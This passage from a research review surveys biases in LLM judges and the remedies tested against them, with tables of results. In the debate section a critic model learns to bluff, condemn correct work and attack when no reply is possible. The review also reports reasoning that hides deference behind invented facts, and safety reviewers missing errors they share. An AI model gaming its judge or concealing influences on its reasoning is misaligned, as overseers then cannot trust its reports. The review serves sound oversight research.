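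Google DeepMind considers this tolerable because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But the solver and critic were the same model, so training rewarded that model for bluffing half the time. The experiment measured only mathematical accuracy and the judge's performance, so it remains unclear whether this training affects the model's honesty elsewhere.

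A further test casts some doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate. The researchers fixed the solutions and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

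### When critics learned spurious objections

A concurrent experiment that Google DeepMind discusses also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, but the judge did worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

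The solver's accuracy still rose. This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. A judge that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones rewards right answers 20 percentage points more often, and so does a judge that accepts 90% and 70%. A general bias toward disbelief therefore needn't push training in the wrong direction, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A bias toward a cue that the solver can add to its own answers is more dangerous, because the judge then directly rewards the solver for adding it.

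The concurrent experiment used easier problems than Google DeepMind's, and its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them. The researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which Google DeepMind believes was meant to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind used a more capable model and adjusted all of its parameters during training.

The length of the critiques may explain more of the difference in results. Critics in the concurrent experiment could write several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's critics also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers restricted them. If length is the explanation, both experiments show that a critic will exploit a weak judge when it can write enough, and their results differ mainly on what happens when it can't. Nobody has tested this by changing only the word limit in the concurrent setup.

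### Shared errors in safety assessments

Developers hope to use AI agents to research whether the next generation of models is safe, and they may use other models to review the results. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from the fact that much safety research is hard to check. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much it proves. If people's judgments on such questions are systematically wrong, training agents to satisfy those judgments will concentrate the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. In most sciences, later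 experiments would expose these mistakes, but here the first clear sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

The errors may also be correlated. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make similar mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an assessment could be badly wrong for this reason even if every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

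Training agents against judges that penalise hedging could remove warranted doubts from the agents' reports. Reviewing models with the same bias would then find those reports more credible because the doubts are missing. Suppose five reviewers each miss a particular kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. If they always miss it together for the same reason, such as the report's confident tone, all five will miss it 20% of the time.

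It is uncertain how far models share these biases. Plausible explanations swayed most of the judges that Cai and colleagues tested, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that errors learned against one judge fooled others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* adds that when several judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't prevent this. But GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo reacted to hedges in opposite directions, even though they came from the same company. Human reviewers also share biases, so the relevant question is whether models' errors overlap more than people's do. Bowkis and colleagues expect so and give an argument for it, but they didn't measure the overlap.

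## Trials of ways to reduce the biases

A developer who finds that a judge penalises hedging can reword its prompt, have it reason before giving a verdict, edit the text it reads, retrain it, or combine its verdicts with those of other judges. Researchers have tried all of these, though many of the trials measured something other than credibility.

### What a remedy has to show

A remedy should shrink the difference between a judge's verdicts on two matched versions of a statement. It must also preserve discriminability (d′), because a judge that calls everything true has no bias against hedging or AAE but is useless. The improvement should hold for cues and settings that the developer didn't tune it on, because nobody can test every way real statements differ.

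A fair test puts the cue on true and false statements alike. Suppose a judge trusts invented citations, and the test attaches them only to false answers. Telling the judge to distrust citations will raise its score whether it starts ignoring them or starts rejecting every answer that has one. Only true answers with invented citations would reveal the difference. Overcorrection is a risk because the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already marked down good answers with invented citations.

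### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested this on Llama-3-70B, using its EMBER benchmark and telling the judge that the epistemic markers "may be deceiving". In a separate test, the judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict.

The table shows the effect of adding a hedge to a correct answer, presented either alone or next to an unhedged wrong answer. The changes in c and d′ are calculated from the published acceptance rates for single answers written by GPT-4.

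| Prompt | Accuracy lost, correct single answers | Change in c | Change in d′ | Accuracy lost, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 points | +0.24 | +0.01 | 16.5 points |
| With the warning | 4.3 points | +0.29 | +0.02 | 14.2 points |
| With reasoning | 13.6 points | +0.42 | −0.52 | 7.7 points |

The researchers conclude that both changes made the judge more robust, but that is true only for pairs. The warning made little difference to either test. This may be partly because it was worded as a reason to be suspicious of hedged answers rather than as an instruction to ignore the hedge.

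Reasoning halved the penalty on pairs and made the judge more accurate overall, but it more than quadrupled the penalty on single answers. Perhaps a judge that reasons about a pair compares the facts, while a judge that reasons about one answer focuses more on the hedge and concludes that the answer is noncommittal. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the results come from one outdated model.

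More specific warnings have done better. Yin and colleagues named and described the bias in the prompt of a judge comparing two answers. They also tried self-review, in which the judge checks its first verdict for the named bias and then decides again. They compared both methods with a separate critic that other researchers had trained to spot four biases in judges. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer when the false one cited invented authorities.

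| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-review | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best here, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while self-review corrected 28. But warnings made all three judges very slightly worse on formatting and barely changed the two weaker judges' preference for length. Self-review was more consistent, improving the results in 20 of 21 cases across seven biases and three judges.

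Self-review may depend on naming the bias in the prompt, which developers can't do for biases they haven't identified. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one, it did as well on answer order and emotional tone as when the bias was named. But its gain shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8 on length and from 5.6 to 2.0 on invented authority.

The trained critic lowered accuracy in five of nine cases on the three biases outside its training. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, although its training covered order bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

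These trials can't rule out overcorrection for authority, confidence and formatting, because Yin and colleagues always put the attractive cue on the wrong answer. Instructions to ignore a cue can also fail. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested kept penalising padding despite such instructions.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning can also make a judge less deferential to authority. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six now-dated models roughly 3,000 questions with known answers. They then repeated each question, adding that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer different from the one the model had given. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to the professor's.

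| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less deferential and the sixth, Claude, more deferential. The same happened when the user, instead of a professor, made the suggestion. But the professor was always wrong, so a model that ignored every expert would have had a perfect score, and the test can't measure whether reasoning helps a model decide when to believe an expert.

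When a model still followed a suggestion, its reasoning often concealed the influence. On questions with a right answer, the model most often gave reasoning that supported another answer, or none, then abruptly switched to the suggested one. Less often, it made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option. The length, grammar and emotional tone of the reasoning were much the same with and without a suggestion, so they do little to help a reader detect its influence.

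Feng and colleagues also looked inside the three open-weight models, estimating which answer the model favored at ten points in its reasoning. When a model ended up agreeing with the suggestion, its preference for that answer had usually grown during the reasoning. They conclude that deference can develop during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt. However, some of this growth is expected because they grouped the cases by the model's final answer.

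The professor is a credibility cue, so the benefit of reasoning extends to at least one kind of source label. It doesn't extend reliably to hedging, as EMBER's single answers show, or to truth bias, since DeepSeek's reasoning model judged more hotel reviews truthful than its ordinary model did. Developers therefore have to test reasoning separately for each cue.

### Swapping the order and adjusting for length

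To cancel order effects, developers commonly show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared this remedy with eight others on five judges, all now dated, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

Soumik found that judges had almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Soumik subtracted the preferences for one position from those for the other, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the judges could also call identical answers a tie. Swapping the order is still worthwhile if even one verdict in ten depends on it.

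Judging a pair of answers twice, with their order swapped, does not reduce a bias toward confident tone, because a confident answer sounds confident in either position. A judge that always prefers the more confident answer will give the same verdict both times, and this consistency may make the verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

Soumik's most successful remedy combined swapping with step-by-step reasoning and separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could be due to chance. Agreement with people tests credibility bias only indirectly, since people may prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth and can be biased themselves.

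Length needs a different correction, because swapping two answers doesn't make them equally long. Soumik cites length-controlled win rates, a method from 2024 that estimates how much length affects a judge's choices and then works out what the result would have been with answers of equal length. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its longer answers multiply its odds of winning by 1.35:

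> adjusted odds = 1.5 / 1.35 = 1.11
>
> adjusted win rate = 1.11 / (1 + 1.11) = 53%

A correction for bias has to fit the model that is judging. When Soumik made answers nearly three times as long without improving them, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer versions. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, though with only 50 pairs this could be due to chance. A correction based on Llama's verdicts would unfairly penalize long answers if Claude were the judge.

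Length can also reflect real content. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. A crude adjustment for length would remove some of the credit that complete answers deserve. Because the method corrects a system's average score, it also doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

### Rewriting statements in a neutral style

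A developer could remove many cues at once by having a model rewrite every statement in the same plain style before the judge sees it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) provides some evidence that restyling reduces one bias, judges' preference for their own writing. Rewriting Llama 3.1 8B's answers in a more attractive style lowered the model's self-preference score from 18.7% to 7.2%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a humorous style lowered it from 8.4% to 5.9%. The researchers checked that the rewriting had little effect on meaning, and suggest that the remaining preference may come from the content.

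Those rewrites were lively, not neutral. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) provides prompts for neutral rewriting, designed to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a peer-review comment. One prompt removes the first person, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and sets a target of 12 to 25 words per sentence. A stricter one turns everything into a statement of fact. For example, it changes a recommendation to add a certain kind of experiment into a statement that the reviewed paper lacks such experiments.

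This kind of rewriting is risky when the judge has to decide what is true. Removing "I'm not sure, but" from an answer about the capital of France doesn't change the claim, but removing "may" from "this drug may cause liver damage" makes the claim stronger, and the stronger claim could be false even though the original was true. A rewriting prompt that deletes every hedge would remove both, and in the second case the judge would blame the speaker for something the speaker never said.

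Translating AAE into standard English raises the same problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes one of the larger checks on whether such translation keeps the meaning. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 tweets from AAE into standard English and back. The originals and the final versions scored an average of 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

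Three native speakers of AAE also checked 2,000 of the tweets. All three agreed 91.3% of the time on whether the meaning had survived. That figure measures agreement among the speakers, not the share of accurate translations. A high average similarity also doesn't rule out small changes that matter to a judge. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly. Translating it as "he is working" turns a statement about a man's habits into a claim about where he is now, which could ruin an alibi.

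Such mistakes would affect only people who write in AAE, so translation could replace a bias against them with a lower d′ for their statements. The researchers argue that translating the input also erases the dialect and leaves the bias against it in place. They cite earlier work in which Black users found it hurtful when a model "corrected" their language. A translation that only the judge reads would do less harm than changing a person's writing, but it would still treat standard English as the form in which people deserve to be believed.

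### Training a judge to treat two dialects alike

Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to give the same score to two versions of a text. Kondapally and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to give the AAE versions of the tweets the same ratings it had given the standard English versions. They used the standard English ratings as the target because these were less negative, and they acknowledge that this makes standard English the reference point for AAE.

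The gap between the dialects shrank for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but for only four when it compared tweets side by side, and it grew for the other eight. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, so the results for individual traits are unreliable. But the training clearly didn't carry over well from single tweets to pairs.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate both dialects fairly. This reduced the bias on pairs and sometimes worked better than the training, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs.

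Equal ratings alone don't show that a judge has improved, because a model that gave every tweet a 3 would also have no gap. For judgments of truth, developers could do better by training the judge to give the correct verdict on both versions of each claim, which would reward accuracy as well as equal treatment.

### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations while it runs. It doesn't require any training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applies it to models that continue AAE text in standard English. The method has three steps:

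1. Find a direction. The researchers gave a model 7,000 pairs of texts, one in AAE and one in standard English, and averaged the difference between its activations for the two.
2. Choose the layers, the successive stages at which a model processes text. The researchers added noise to the AAE features in a sentence, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to make the model favour an AAE continuation.
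3. Add the direction. Each time the model runs, the program adds the direction to its activations in those four layers.

> new activation = old activation + β × w × v

Here v is the direction for a given layer, w is larger for layers that had more effect, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β on one set of tweets and reported results on another.

The table shows how often each model chose an AAE continuation for an AAE text, and how often it gave the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral).

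| Model | AAE continuation, before | After | Same label, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 58.3% | 74% | 86% |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 56.9% | 73% | 77% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 43.8% | 66.2% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 61.0% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 51% | 65% |

Steering worked better than every alternative the researchers tried, including prompts and a light form of fine-tuning. The models still chose standard English continuations for standard English texts about as often as before, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. Phi-3, though, became worse at predicting standard English text, with perplexity up by 19.4%. Three AAE speakers on the research team, who didn't know which texts came from the steered models, judged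 the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the ordinary text better in 9.8%.

The labels are the most similar of these results to a judge's verdict, and they became more consistent. But a model that labelled every tweet "neutral" would score 100% for consistency, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. None of the tests involved judging whether a claim was true.

Steering a judge toward AAE also might not make it fairer to people who use the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that older models associated AAE with words such as "ignorant". A direction that makes a model more likely to write in AAE might strengthen those associations, which would make the judge less fair. A test of truth verdicts would have to check for this. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so customers who use a closed model through its developer's interface can't apply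 it.

### Panels of judges

Developers can change how they reach a verdict without changing the judge itself. One way is debate, which helped judges that checked the critic's claims. Training with a critic, however, worked for Google DeepMind only with a limit on the critic's words. A simpler way is to take the majority verdict of several judges.

The majority verdict of three judges that are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but shared errors reduce that gain.

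*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* takes this into account with a correlation, ρ, between the judges' errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges are always right or wrong together. The formula assumes that each question has its own chance, q, of getting a right answer from a judge. The average of q is the judge's accuracy, p, and a larger ρ means that questions differ more in how hard they are. For three judges with a p of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.7:

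> s = 1/ρ − 1 = 0.43
>
> a = p × s = 0.30
>
> average of q² = a(a + 1) / [s(s + 1)] = 0.637
>
> average of q³ = 0.637 × (a + 2) / (s + 2) = 0.603
>
> panel accuracy = 3 × 0.637 − 2 × 0.603 = 0.70

The panel is correct about 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as one judge. A ρ of 0.7 is realistic, since ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 when the researchers asked the same MiniMax model for several verdicts on each item, and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

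Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. A mixed panel could still cancel out opposite biases, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on hedged answers. To build such a panel, a developer would first have to measure each judge's bias. The correlation between judges' errors isn't enough, because judges can also share errors on questions that are hard.

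### A mathematical guarantee

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee that a bias will rarely change a judge's published scores by much. Their method starts by measuring how far the judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. It then pulls all the scores toward a central value and adds a little random noise. The guarantee has this form:

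> chance that the change in published scores exceeds τ ≤ δ

The developer chooses τ, the largest acceptable change, and δ, how often a larger one may occur. The guarantee requires the typical change in scores, Δ, to be small enough:

> Δ < τ / √(2/δ)

In the main results, τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, so Δ has to be below 0.035. If reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the method would have to shrink each score's distance from the centre to less than 18% of its original size. With a centre of 3, an answer that scored 5 would end up with about 3.35.

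Shrinking limits how far a bias can move a score, but it doesn't correct the order of the scores. If a judge gives a badly argued answer 4 because of its neat formatting and a better one 3.5, the first will still score higher after both move toward 3. The noise may change their order, but only at random. The guarantee also holds with almost no noise, so most of the protection comes from making all the scores more alike.

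On a benchmark of 500 questions, the new rankings correlated 61–99% with the original ones for four now-dated judges. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the method keeps useful information. But the original rankings were biased, so a high correlation could also mean that much of the bias remains.

The guarantee covers one fixed set of answers and the kinds of change that the developer measured. It extends to unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than the measured ones. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. If the developer tests too few changes, the estimate of Δ may be too low. Because the guarantee is about averages, it can hold even if a small group is harmed. With a δ of 0.01, 1% of changes may exceed the limit, and all of these could affect speakers of the same dialect.

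### How the remedies compare

No remedy has yet met all three conditions in a test of truth verdicts. Self-review has the most consistent results, but only in tests that couldn't detect overcorrection for several of the cues.

| Remedy | Effect on the bias | Telling true from false | New cues and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a cue | Large for invented authority, small for hedging | Better on one-sided tests | Varies by cue |
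| Reasoning first | Less deference in five of six models | Better on pairs, worse on single hedged answers | Inconsistent |
| Self-review | Better in 20 of 21 cases | Better, mostly on one-sided tests | Often weaker if the bias isn't named |
| Swapping the order | Cancels order effects | Turns some verdicts into ties | No help with tone |
| Adjusting for length | Corrects average scores | May penalise complete answers | Must fit each judge |
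| Neutral rewriting | Restyling reduces self-preference | May change the claim | Untested on truth verdicts |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Helps on half of the traits | Untested on truth verdicts | Carries over poorly to pairs |
| Activation steering | More consistent labels | Untested on truth verdicts | Needs access to internals |
| Panels | Little help with shared biases | Small gains | Depends on shared errors |
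| Bias-bounded evaluation | Limits changes in scores | No guarantee | Only biases no larger than those measured |
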